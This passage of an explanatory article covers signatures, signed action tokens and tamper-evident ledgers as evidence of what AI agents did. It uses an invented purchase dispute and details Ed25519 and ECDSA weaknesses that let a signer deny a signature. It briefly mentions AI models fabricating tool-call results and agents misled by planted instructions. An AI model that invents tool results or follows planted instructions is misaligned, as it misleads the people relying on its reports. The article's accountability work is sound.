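# Signatures and Append-Only Ledgers as Proof of What AI Systems Did

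## What it means for an actor to be unable to deny an action

Non-repudiation means that an actor cannot credibly deny making a record, because others can show evidence that it did. The idea comes from commerce, where each party can produce a signed contract in court, and cryptographers have worked on an electronic equivalent since the 1970s. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies let AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, send messages and place orders for them. In one proposed design, the agent or the organisation running it signs a record of each action. The signed record, called an action token, goes into a ledger, a store that accepts new entries and in which nobody can change or remove an old one without detection.

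Consider an order between two invented companies. Alder has a purchasing agent, and the agent orders 400 units of a part from a supplier, Birch, at $130 each, or $52,000 in all. Alder wanted 40 units, which would have cost $5,200. Birch holds a token for the larger order. Alder is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and it now denies the order. Several denials are open to it:

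- "We did not sign it." Birch or an outsider invented the order, or added a zero to it.
- "Someone stole our key." The signature passes every check, but a thief made it with Alder's signing key, the secret number that produces Alder's signatures.
- "Someone signed it later than it says." The date on the token is false, and by the true date Alder had stopped using that key.
- "Someone changed the ledger." The entry Birch points to differs from the one the agent stored.
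- "Someone misled the agent." The agent did place the order, but only because it read a false stock figure or an instruction that an outsider had planted.
- "The agent had no authority." Alder never allowed it to spend $52,000.

These claims need different evidence. Checking the signature gives a judge strong evidence about whether Alder's key signed the order, but none about how much Alder allowed the agent to spend.

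### What non-repudiation provides

Alder's managers can always say that they never ordered 400 units. According to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a non-repudiation service does not prevent anyone from repudiating a communication, but supplies evidence that someone can store and later show to a third party. The glossary distinguishes this technical sense from a legal one, which depends on who possessed or controlled the key. It divides a complete service into six phases. First, a party requests evidence. When the action occurs, a process involving the party who might later deny it generates the evidence, which then passes to whoever may need it. The holder verifies the evidence and stores it. If a dispute arises, someone retrieves the evidence and verifies it again. The first five phases take place before any dispute. If Birch files the order without verifying the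 signature, it may not learn until arbitration that the signature is useless as evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has softened its wording on whether a signatory can deny a signature. In an earlier edition of its signature standard, NIST (2000) wrote that the signatory "cannot, at a later time, repudiate the signature". In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signatory "cannot easily repudiate" it. NIST also changed its description of how the recipient can use a signature, from "in proving" its origin to "as evidence in demonstrating" it.

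The change matches an argument in Roe's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Cryptography and Evidence*. No mathematical proof can establish whether two companies agreed on a contract, because that is a fact about the world. An adjudicator has observations and prior beliefs, which together may be very convincing and still be wrong. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Roe adds that the adjudicator need not be a court. A merchant's insurer might pay a claim based on the same evidence, using its own standard of acceptable risk. The people arguing may have had no part in the disputed event, and both sides may be sincere. Sincere disagreement seems especially likely with an AI agent, since Alder's staff could honestly believe that they had bought 40 units.

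Definitions of the word also vary. NIST's glossary entry for *non-repudiation* includes some that concern only the integrity and origin of data, and others that concern protection against a person "falsely denying having performed a particular action". A token is a piece of data about an action. A signature on it can meet the narrower definitions whatever the token contains, but meets the wider ones only if the token is true.

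Non-repudiation of origin gives Birch evidence that Alder sent the order, and non-repudiation of receipt gives Alder evidence that Birch received it. With both, Alder cannot credibly deny sending the order and Birch cannot credibly deny receiving it.

### Hashes and shared secrets

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a digest. NIST expects that, for the functions it approves, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same digest. If Birch changes "40" to "400" in an order, the order no longer matches its original digest. But a digest alone doesn't identify who produced it. Anyone can compute one, so Birch could alter the order and hash the new version.

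A message authentication code adds a secret key *K* that only Alder and Birch know. Alder computes a code from *K* and the order, and sends it with the order. Birch repeats the computation. If the codes match, Birch knows that no outsider invented or altered the order.

Birch can also work out that Alder sent the message, since only the two of them know *K* and Birch did not compute the code. The reasoning is sound, but a judge would have only Birch's word that Birch did not compute it. *Risks of PKI*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the same case with a message reading "Pay Bob $1,000,000.00, signed Alice". Bob knows that the message is genuine but cannot prove it to a judge, since he could have computed the code himself. Roe finds this weakness in Kerberos, a network login system in which two communicating programs share a key. In a dispute, neither program's records can be used to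 tell the messages that passed between them from ones that either side made up afterwards. The problem gets worse when more parties share the key. If Alder used one key with ten suppliers, any of them could pose as Alder to the other nine.

Non-repudiation depends on the design of the whole system and on who holds which key. Roe accepts that some protocols built on shared keys can resolve some kinds of dispute, and that some uses of public-key cryptography resolve none.

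### Digital signatures

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, called the problem the "threat of dispute" and saw that either party to a transaction could cause it. A dishonest stockbroker might forge client orders to hide unauthorised trades, and a client might disclaim a genuine order after it lost money. The electronic authentication of the time protected them from outsiders but not from each other. They needed a mark that anyone could recognise but only one person could make. Since anyone can copy a digital signal perfectly, Diffie and Hellman reasoned that such a mark "must be recognizable without being known".

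They proposed a pair of keys, which would give Alder a secret operation, *D*, and a public operation, *E*, that undoes it. Nobody can feasibly work out *D* from *E*. To sign an order *M*, Alder computes *D*(*M*) and sends the result to Birch. Birch applies *E* to recover the order, since *E*(*D*(*M*)) = *M*, and keeps *D*(*M*) as evidence. A judge can run the same check. Neither Birch nor the judge can sign a different order as Alder, so the judge no longer has to take Birch's word for who signed the order.

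In 1976, Diffie and Hellman described the search for a practical public-key system as still largely open, but they also reported a partial solution from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that shows the principle in its simplest form. It needs only a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Suppose Alder wants to sign a single "yes" or "no". It picks two secret random numbers, one for each answer, and publishes *f* of each. To sign "yes", it reveals the "yes" number. Anyone can apply *f* to that number and check that the result matches the published value. Birch cannot change the answer to "no", because it has never seen the "no" number and cannot compute it. A longer message needs a pair of numbers for every bit, and signing makes the message about a hundred times longer.

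Roe later explained similarly that a signature is hard to deny because it makes a secret value public. On this view, a private key is a compact store of all the signatures its owner could make but hasn't yet.

Current practice follows the same outline with better mathematics. NIST's 2023 standard approves three families of algorithm (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA). In most versions, the signer hashes the message and computes the signature from the resulting digest and the private key. The verifier hashes the message again and checks the signature against the new digest and the signer's public key. If anyone has added a zero to Alder's order, the digest changes and the check fails. NIST does not expect these algorithms to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for evidence that has to last for decades.

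### Certificates

A valid signature shows that whoever made it had the private key matching a certain public key, but not whose key it is. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the signatory was the President of the United States. Diffie and Hellman proposed a public directory of names and keys, and warned that its operators must protect it from unauthorised changes. A certificate serves the same purpose as one directory entry. It contains an owner's identity and public key, and is signed by a certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust. Birch first checks the authority's signature on Alder's certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the order. The authority may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that everyone knows in advance.

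Designers have begun to give such certificates to AI agents. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, each agent's certificate leads back to the root key of a common registry. The private key stays in a kernel, a protected layer of software beneath the agent. The agent's own program can request a signature but never has access to the key. *InterSAGE* concludes that if the signature and the chain of certificates are valid, the named agent performed the recorded action, and the only way left to deny it is to claim that someone compromised the kernel.

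That conclusion holds only if every entry the kernel signs is accurate. A fault could make it sign a token for 40 units while an order for 400 goes out, and the signature would still be valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, gives a more careful account, in which each participant signs a record of what its own agents did and so commits itself to the record's accuracy. The signature does not prove that the action happened. The commitment may be enough for Birch, since Alder would then have to explain why it had signed a false record of its own agent's order.

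Birch also has to trace the agent to someone who can pay. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of a national identity system for agents in China, describes accountability as resting on two links. A signature or similar proof ties the action to the agent, and a credential ties the agent to a person. If either link is missing, a token that names "purchasing agent 7" is of little use to Birch. The same arrangement protects the principal, because nobody can use it to attribute to Alder an order that its agent's key never signed. But an injured party still needs conventional evidence for anything an agent does outside the protocol's signed or otherwise credentialed exchanges.

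### Non-repudiation for AI agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one session, so a signature on a single message covers little of what people may later dispute. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) is mainly about research results that authors cannot alter or deny, but it extends the idea to agents and gives a formal definition.

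Keita and Homan start with a designation, a rule that selects which actions the record must account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launching of sub-agents. For every designated action, the record must contain an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session's sequence. Afterwards no party, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. This is a stronger requirement than a signature from Alder, which mainly protects Birch against Alder, because Keita and Homan also want protection against an operator that rewrites its own history.

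Suppose Alder's agent asks Birch for a quote, receives a price of $130, and then orders 400 units. Under the definition, Alder cannot claim that there was no order, that the order was for 40 units, or that the agent ordered before seeing the price. The log is the authoritative record of the agent's inputs and outputs. Running the agent again would not settle a disagreement about them, because the same model may give a different output.

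To fix the positions, Keita and Homan use a chain of hashes. The link for entry *j* is

link(*j*) = Hash(entry *j* ‖ link(*j* − 1)),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Each link thus depends on every earlier entry. A server signs the opening record and the final link, so anyone who deletes, inserts or moves an entry breaks the chain from that point on. (Many ledgers use Merkle trees, which combine hashes in branches instead of a single line.) When several agents work at once there may be no single sequence, and each entry then names the agent or sub-agent that acted.

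Binding the entries is of little use if the agent can act without leaving one. Keita and Homan therefore require completeness, meaning that no path through the software may let a designated action take effect before the system has committed its entry. Instructing the agent to keep its own log is not enough, because a bug or a compromised operator could cause an action to go unrecorded. Their own implementation, K-Veritas, places a recording hook between the agent and its tools to commit each entry before the action occurs. Every designated action therefore has an entry, but an entry may also exist for an action that was attempted and failed.

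The record covers only the kinds of events that the system designated before the session began. If these include messages and tool calls but not file reads, the record will show that the agent ordered 400 units but not the stock report from which it took the number. Alder could then blame a false report, and nobody could check that claim against the record.

Even a generous designation records only what the agent did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation from intent non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation is evidence that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and it is reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also show that people understood and intended the specific effect. It remains an open problem because a model uses probabilistic reasoning to turn the task a person approved into a particular command,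 and that step leaves no cryptographic record. Alder could accept every entry as genuine and still argue that someone had tricked the agent, or that the agent had no authority to spend $52,000.

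## How a signed token binds the actor who made it

Signed tokens can answer Alder's simplest denial, "We did not sign it." If Alder's agent signs a record of every order and nobody else can produce that signature, Birch can answer the denial without Alder's help. Alder must also be unable to make one signature that fits two different orders, since it could then show a judge whichever order was smaller. Designers have long built signature schemes to stop forgery by outsiders, but some widely used schemes do not stop a signer from doing this.

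### Building a token

Suppose Alder's agent has received Birch's quote and now orders the 400 units. The harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, fills in seven fields.

| Field | Alder's value | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | purchasing-agent-7.alder.example | Leads to a certificate, and so to Alder |
| Action | Order of item P-7, 400 units at 13,000 cents each | What Alder says its agent did |
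| Input hash | Digest of the stock report and Birch's quote | Evidence of what the agent had read |
| Output hash | Digest of the order message | Link to the message that Birch received |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:05:09 UTC | When the order went out, by Alder's clock |
| Sequence number | 3 | Place in the session, after the request and the quote |
| Previous hash | Digest of token 2 | Link to the earlier record |

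The hashes keep the stock report and the order message out of the token, which may be sent to auditors and outlast ordinary logs. Alder and Birch must keep the originals, since nobody can recover a report from its hash. A hash gives little privacy to a short input, because anyone who suspects that the input was a stock figure below 1,000 can hash every candidate and look for a match.

A signature covers bytes, and the same fields can take many byte forms. Most designs write tokens in JSON, a text format of names and values in which a program may list the fields in any order and add spaces freely. Any such change would alter the digest and break the signature. RFC 8785, a published scheme for putting JSON into one fixed form, removes the choice. It sorts the names, drops optional spaces, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. Alder's token becomes a single line (with shortened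 digests):

```
{"action":{"item":"P-7","quantity":400,"type":"order","unit_price_cents":13000},"agent":"purchasing-agent-7.alder.example","input_hash":"9c1f…","output_hash":"41d0…","prev_hash":"e7a2…","seq":3,"time":"2026-11-03T14:05:09Z"}
```

The harness signs this line with Alder's key and attaches the signature. To verify the token, Birch removes the signature, puts the remaining fields back into the fixed form, and checks the signature against the public key in Alder's certificate. It should not trust a public key that arrives inside the token, because a forger could supply one. Birch then hashes the order message in its inbox and compares the result with the output hash. If they match, the token describes the message that Birch received.

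A signature protects only the bytes that go into it, and designers can leave a field out by mistake. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that catches AI models inventing the results of tool calls. The harness records each call and protects the record with a message authentication code, using a key the model never sees. Like any such code, it would not settle a dispute between companies. The code covers only an identifier, the tool's name, two hashes and the time. Someone could therefore change the result count from 3 to 5 and the check would still pass, although Basu writes that such a change would invalidate the code. Anyone with the raw output could still expose the change through the output hash.

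### The drafts of 2026

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose formats for such tokens. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and each expires after six months at most. None of the three is a standard. Two call the tokens "receipts", and the third calls them "audit records".

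*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, April 2026) sets out a format in which the agent's public key is also its name. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, August 2026) mainly addresses the logging duties in the European Union's AI Act. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, August 2026) proposes a smaller format for places with no network connection.

| | Dembowski | Sharif | Sahu |
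|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | Its Ed25519 public key | A web-style identifier | An optional name that the signer supplies |
| Input and output | Hashes of the action's input and result, both of which may be empty | Optional hashes of what the agent received and produced | No set fields |
| Byte form | Sorted names, no spaces | RFC 8785 | A fixed order of its own, with sorting inside the action's details |
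| Signature | Ed25519, required | ECDSA, optional | Ed25519, required |
| Expiry | October 2026 | February 2027 | February 2027 |

Similar fields can record different data. In Sharif's format, the input hash covers what the agent received, such as the stock report, while in Dembowski's, the input hash for a tool call covers what the agent passed to the tool, which for Alder is the order itself. If Alder later says that a false stock figure misled its agent, Sharif's hash would help test the claim. Dembowski's would help only if the session also contained a token for the step in which the agent read the report.

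The drafts have much in common. Sahu compares the August format with seven others, including Sharif's, and says that signing records, chaining them by hashes and checking them offline are not new. Offline checking is still valuable to Birch because it needs only the tokens and a public key obtained through a separate channel, so Alder cannot obstruct it by refusing to cooperate or by closing down. According to Sahu, commercial software for Mac computers already uses the August format, and four separate programs can verify it.

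### What outsiders cannot do

Cryptographers define security against forgery as a game between a referee and an attacker:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature is valid and it never asked for a signature on that message.

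The scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Birch has much the same power as the attacker has in the second step, because it can vary its quotes to lead Alder's agent to sign hundreds of orders at prices Birch picked. If the scheme is unforgeable, those signed orders will not help Birch produce a signed order for 400 units when Alder signed only one for 40.

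Ed25519, the scheme in Dembowski's and Sahu's drafts, shows how such a guarantee arises. It uses points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. One fixed point, *B*, is public. Alder's secret is a number *s*, and its public key is the point *A* = *sB*, meaning *B* added to itself *s* times. Computing *A* from *s* is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute *s* from *A*. To sign a token *m*, Alder's software takes these steps:

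1. It derives a number *r* from its secret and the token, and computes the point *R* = *rB*.
2. It computes *h* = Hash(*R*, *A*, *m*).
3. It computes *S* = *r* + *hs*, keeping only the remainder after division by *L*, a prime number slightly above 2²⁵².

The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*). Birch recomputes *h* and checks that

8*SB* = 8*R* + 8*hA*.

For an honest signature this holds, because *SB* = *rB* + *hsB* = *R* + *hA*.

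Ed25519 dates from 2011 and spread to WhatsApp and much of the web before anyone had published a full proof. In *The Provable Security of Ed25519* (2021), Brendel, Cremers and colleagues supplied one. The core of the argument is that a successful forger could be used to extract the secret. Imagine running the forger twice from the moment it commits to *R*, with a different hash value each time. Its two answers are *S*₁ = *r* + *h*₁*s* and *S*₂ = *r* + *h*₂*s*, and subtracting them gives

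*s* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (*h*₁ − *h*₂).

So anyone who can forge a signature can also compute *s* from *A*, which is widely believed to be infeasible. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, as most proofs of this kind do.

Ordinary unforgeability does not stop an outsider from turning one valid signature on a token into another. The original Ed25519 software accepts *S* + *L* wherever it accepts *S*. Brendel and colleagues cite the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox as an example of the harm. Recipients altered the signatures on payments before the payments reached the public ledger, then claimed that the transfers had failed. The sender searched for its exact signature, did not find it, and paid again. The standardised version of Ed25519 rejects any *S* of *L* or more, and Brendel and colleagues proved that this check prevents outsiders from making a second valid signature. The check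 matters in Sahu's format because each token includes a hash computed over the previous token and its signature.

### When the signer is the adversary

In the forgery game, the referee generates the key honestly and the attacker never sees the secret half. But when Alder denies a signature, Birch needs protection against Alder, which made its own key and knows the secret half. A proof of unforgeability therefore gives no assurance about keys that their owners chose in order to cheat.

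Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021) give definitions for this situation in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*. A scheme has message-bound signatures if nobody can feasibly produce a public key, a signature and two different messages such that the signature is valid for both under that key, even when free to construct the key in any way. Cremers and colleagues note that without this property, a signer could sign one message and later claim to have signed the other.

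Exclusive ownership ties a signature to a single key. Its strongest form makes it infeasible to produce one signature that is valid under two different public keys, even for someone who chooses both keys and both messages. Without it, Alder and a shell company it controls could sign an order with a signature valid under both their keys, and each could then say the other had placed it. If a weaker form of the property also fails, an outsider can construct a new key that fits a signature an honest party has already made. An early version of the protocol behind Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, had this flaw. Website owners proved control of a site by posting a signed challenge. With RSA signatures, an attacker could make a new key pair that fitted the posted signature, claim the challenge as its own, and obtain a certificate for someone else's site.

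### One signature for every order

Ed25519 stops outsiders from claiming Alder's honest signatures in this way. But its original and standardised forms are not message-bound, and the verification equation shows why.

The curve has 8*L* points. *B* generates *L* of them, and honest keys all lie in that group. The curve also has eight points of small order, which become the zero point when multiplied by 8. (The zero point works like the number 0, so adding it to another point changes nothing.) Suppose Alder registers one of these eight points as its public key *A*. Then 8*hA* is zero whatever *h* is, and Birch's check shrinks to

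8*SB* = 8*R*.

The message entered the equation only through *h*, which has dropped out, so Alder can pick any number *S*, set *R* = *SB*, and attach (*R*, *S*) to the order for 400 units. Birch's software reports a valid signature. In the dispute, Alder produces an order for 40 units with the same signature, and the judge's software reports that this one is valid too, as it would for any other message. Alder could also point out that such a key has no secret, so anyone could have signed.

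The factor of 8 in the equation, called the cofactor, makes the trick work every time, but the trick can still work without it. Some software omits the cofactor and checks *SB* = *R* + *hA*. With a key of order 8, the signature then fits only messages whose *h* makes *hA* zero, or about one in eight. Alder would need to try a few versions of the smaller order, perhaps changing the time by a second, until one passed. If Alder's key is the zero point, every message passes even without the cofactor.

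Brendel and colleagues proved that verifiers can fix this problem by rejecting public keys that are small-order points, as the widely used library LibSodium does. For any other key, one signature can fit two tokens only if Hash(*R*, *A*, *m*) leaves the same remainder for both when divided by *L*. Finding such a pair would take on the order of 2¹²⁶ hash computations, which is infeasible.

Birch needs to test Alder's key only once, by multiplying it by 8 and checking whether the result is zero. A certification authority could do this before issuing a certificate. Authorities commonly check that an applicant holds a key by having them sign a random challenge, but that is not enough here, because a signature that is valid for every message is also valid for the challenge.

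In their drafts, neither Dembowski nor Sahu tells verifiers to reject small-order keys. Dembowski's draft is more exposed because each agent's key is its identity and no authority has to examine that key. Software libraries also vary. According to the lib25519 documentation, Ed25519 is designed for unforgeability, and some applications need properties it does not provide. The listed features of *noble-ed25519*, a JavaScript library, include "non-repudiation / exclusive ownership" and compliance with ZIP 215, a set of rules from the cryptocurrency Zcash that does not exclude small-order keys. A company that wants message binding should therefore find out which checks its own settings apply.

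Even with an honest key, Alder can make a signature that some libraries accept and others reject, because only some include the cofactor in verification. Cinal and Sobolewski (2025) explain how in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*. Alder adds a small-order point *T* to *R*, so that *R* = *rB* + *T*, and computes *S* as usual. Software that includes the cofactor multiplies both sides of the verification equation by 8, which removes *T*, and accepts the signature. Software that leaves it out rejects the signature because the two sides differ by *T*. Birch might accept an order in good faith and learn in arbitration that the expert's program rejects its signature.

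The standards are partly responsible. Both the internet specification for Ed25519 and the NIST signature standard give the equation with the cofactor, then add that checking the stricter one without it is "sufficient, but not required". Cinal and Sobolewski read this to mean that software may accept a signature because it passes the stricter equation but may not reject one for failing it. Many programmers have read it to mean that they can use either equation. In *Taming the many EdDSAs*, Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko (2020) tested popular libraries on edge cases and found that most did not follow the latest recommendations. Birch can protect itself by accepting only orders whose signatures pass the stricter equation, since any signature that passes it also passes the other.

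### ECDSA and ML-DSA

Sharif's draft offers optional ECDSA signatures "for non-repudiation", but Cremers and colleagues list ECDSA among the schemes that are not message-bound. The trick here is different and uses a key that looks ordinary. An ECDSA signature is a pair (*r*, *s*), where *r* is the horizontal coordinate of a point *kG*, *G* is a fixed public point, and *k* is a random number the signer picks. The opposite point, −*kG*, has the same horizontal coordinate. For a message with digest *e* and a private key *d*, the verifier in effect computes the point ((*e* + *rd*)/*s*)*G* and compares its horizontal coordinate with *r*.

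Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the digests of the orders for 40 and 400 units. Alder picks *k*, which fixes *r*, and then chooses its private key to suit:

*d* = −(*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2*r*.

With this key, *e*₁ + *rd* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2, and *e*₂ + *rd* is its negative. Alder sets *s* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2*k*. The verifier then computes *kG* for one order and −*kG* for the other, and accepts both.

This trick would be hard to carry out with a token. Alder must settle every byte of both tokens, including the hash of Birch's quote, before it makes the key. If Birch puts a random number in each quote and accepts only certificates issued before the quote, Alder cannot make the key in time. The trick also exposes Alder's private key, since anyone who sees both orders can compute *d* from the formula. A company might accept that exposure if it wants to claim that somebody else signed.

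Cremers and colleagues propose a general fix they call the BUFF transformation. The signer hashes the message together with the public key, signs the digest, and attaches the digest to the signature, which adds one digest to each token. The verifier recomputes the digest and rejects the signature if it differs. One signature can then be valid for two messages or two keys only if someone finds two inputs with the same hash.

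ML-DSA, which NIST standardised to withstand quantum computers, does well by comparison. It derives from Dilithium, and Cremers and colleagues showed that the version of Dilithium in the third round of NIST's competition had both message binding and exclusive ownership. Dilithium needs no repair because its signatures already contain a hash that depends on the message and the public key, and ML-DSA keeps that part of the design. But newer schemes are not always better. Falcon, another finalist in the competition, had message binding but lacked exclusive ownership.

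### Two readings of the same token

A sound signature scheme establishes which bytes Alder signed, but Alder and Birch can still disagree about what those bytes mean if their programs parse the JSON differently.

Sometimes the result is only a false alarm. If Alder had written its price in dollars, a Python program might write 130.0 where a JavaScript program writes 130, and a genuine signature would fail verification. RFC 8785 prevents this by specifying how numbers are written. Dembowski describes the April draft's byte form as equivalent to RFC 8785, but the draft's rules cover only the order of names, spacing and text encoding. Sahu advises implementers to avoid fractions and use whole numbers of a small, stated unit, which is why Alder's token gives the price in cents.

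A more serious problem arises when both programs accept the token but read different orders from it. Suppose the text Birch receives contains "quantity":40 and, later, "quantity":400. The JSON specification discourages repeated names but doesn't forbid them. Many programs keep the last value, and others keep the first. Birch's signature checker keeps the last, rebuilds the line with 400, and reports a valid signature. Its warehouse program keeps the first and ships 40 units. Birch holds a valid signature for an order that its warehouse program did not read, and either company can argue for the number it prefers.

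Extra fields create a similar weakness. Under Sahu's rules, a verifier ignores any top-level field it does not recognise and leaves it out of the signed bytes, so that future versions can add fields without breaking old software. Someone could add "pack_size":10 to Alder's token and the signature would still verify. If Birch's warehouse program supported that field, it would read an order for 4,000 units, most of which Alder never signed for. A later token containing a hash of this one would expose the addition, but the newest token in a log has no successor yet.

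Birch can avoid these disputes by rejecting tokens with repeated names, keeping the exact bytes it received, and having its warehouse program read only the line that the signature checker rebuilt. Sahu's draft similarly links tokens by hashing the previous token exactly as transmitted, so two programs can agree on the order of tokens even if they disagree about the fixed form.

### What the signature commits Alder to

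If Alder's key has passed the small-order test, both companies use the same verification rule, and their programs read the token the same way, Alder cannot credibly deny signing the token unless someone stole the key. The token states that Alder's agent ordered 400 units, and by signing it Alder has committed itself to the accuracy of that statement. The signature does not prove that the agent placed the order, because the private key, as Sahu puts it, "signs whatever it is given". The time in the token is likewise only a reading from the signer's own clock.

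A reader may infer too much from an accurate token. Sharif's format lets the harness write a token before the action, in which case "success" means only that the action was permitted. If the network then failed, Alder would hold an accurate token marked "success" for an order that never reached Birch. Dembowski's procedure, by contrast, signs and stores the token for a permitted action only after the action has finished, so a crash before the token is stored could leave Birch with an order that has no token.

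How much Birch should trust a token depends partly on whom it helps. If Alder signed a token for a $52,000 order, the token is persuasive because Alder had no obvious reason to invent a debt of its own. If Alder's harness wrote a token stating that Alder's software blocked the order, the signature would be just as valid, but Birch would have less reason to believe the token because Alder would benefit from the claim.

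## How a ledger keeps a token from being altered or withdrawn

As long as Birch keeps the token, it can show that Alder signed the order for 400 units. But other tokens from the same session may exist only on Alder's computers, so an auditor who asks for them later gets only what Alder chooses to hand over. Supporters of signed tokens therefore want every token to go into a ledger soon after the agent acts, so that Alder cannot later replace a token or pretend it never existed.

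### Hash chains

Alder's tokens already form the simplest kind of ledger, a hash chain, because each contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the session produced five tokens: a request for a quote, Birch's quote, the order, Birch's confirmation, and the agent's message telling Alder's staff what it had bought. If an intruder changed 400 to 40 in token 3, that token's hash would no longer match the one stored in token 4.

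Alder has more power than the intruder, because it holds both the signing key and the whole chain. It can rebuild the chain from any point:

1. It changes the quantity in token 3 to 40 and signs the token again.
2. It puts the hash of the new token 3 into token 4 and signs that again.
3. It does the same for token 5.

The new chain passes every check, and a computer could rebuild hundreds of tokens very quickly. Alder can also drop tokens from the end without rebuilding any. Toraman (2026) notes in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that a reader can detect deletions from the middle of a chain but not from the end.

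A hash held by another party prevents Alder from rewriting a token undetected. Birch has the original token 3, which contains the hash of token 2, and token 2 contains the hash of token 1. Alder cannot change any of the three without contradicting something it signed and sent. Tokens 4 and 5 lack this protection. If token 5 shows that Alder's staff learned of the 400 units the same afternoon and did not object, Alder has a good reason to rewrite it.

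Some designs therefore give the chain to an outsider. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, objects that a company running an agent can alter any log it controls, and proposes an independent custodian that checks each new token against the chain before accepting it. The links in this proposal are

link(*j*) = Hash(digest of token *j* ‖ link(*j* − 1) ‖ time ‖ agent's name).

The time and the name go into the link separately, so the custodian can check the sequence of an agent's actions without reading what the agent bought.

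Chains are slow to check because showing that an early entry belongs to a long chain requires data for every entry after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving that a chain of 80 million events contained one randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes of data. Their tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

### A tree of eight tokens

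Suppose a ledger holds eight tokens from several companies, *t*0 to *t*7, and Alder's order is *t*3. The operator hashes each token, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. In the diagram, h0123 is the hash covering tokens *t*0 to *t*3.

```
                    root
              /              \
         h0123                h4567
        /     \              /     \
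     h01       h23        h45       h67
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
   |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
   t0   t1   t2   t3    t4   t5   t6   t7
```

This is a Merkle tree, in the form that *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies. The operator puts a 0 byte in front of each token and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these bytes, the operator could join each pair of hashes (such as h2 and h3) end to end and present it as a single entry, so the same root would fit both a ledger of eight tokens and a ledger of four entries.

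The operator signs the root. To prove to Birch that the ledger contains *t*3, it sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: h2, h01 and h4567. Birch already has the token and computes the rest:

```
h3    = Hash(0 ‖ t3)
h23   = Hash(1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)
h0123 = Hash(1 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)
root  = Hash(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)
```

If the result equals the signed root, the order is in the ledger. Birch learns this without seeing any other company's tokens. If the operator had replaced *t*3 with an order for 40 units, h3 and every hash above it, including the root, would be different. To keep the old root, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible.

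An inclusion proof concerns a single root, and a dishonest operator could sign a new root over a changed set of tokens. A consistency proof rules this out. Suppose Birch saved the signed root when the ledger had six entries, and two more have arrived since. The operator sends h45, h67 and h0123, and Birch computes both roots:

```
six-entry root   = Hash(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45)

h4567            = Hash(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
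eight-entry root = Hash(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)
```

If both results match the roots that the operator signed, both roots were computed from the same h0123 and h45, so the first six tokens have not changed. If the operator had altered *t*3 between signing the two roots, h0123 would have changed too. Its old value would give the wrong eight-entry root, and its new value the wrong six-entry root.

The proofs stay short as the ledger grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a ledger of a million entries, an inclusion proof has about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a consistency proof has at most 21 hashes.

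*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a working system that keeps a tree of AI agents' actions on the user's own computer. With 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs took up 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave an agent's actions out of a tree.

A ledger's owner can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. Zhang acknowledges that anyone with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, edit the stored entries and build a new tree over them. If Alder ran the ledger itself and nobody else had saved a root, its proofs for an order of 40 units would pass every check after such a rebuild. The tree reduces the computation needed to check an entry, but the protection comes from signed roots that other people already hold.

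### From laboratory notebooks to RFC 9943

The idea of a record that its keeper cannot secretly rewrite began with disputes over who invented something first. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took the laboratory notebook as their model. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and the inventor leaves none blank, so it is hard to add an entry later without leaving signs, whereas a digital file can be changed without leaving any.

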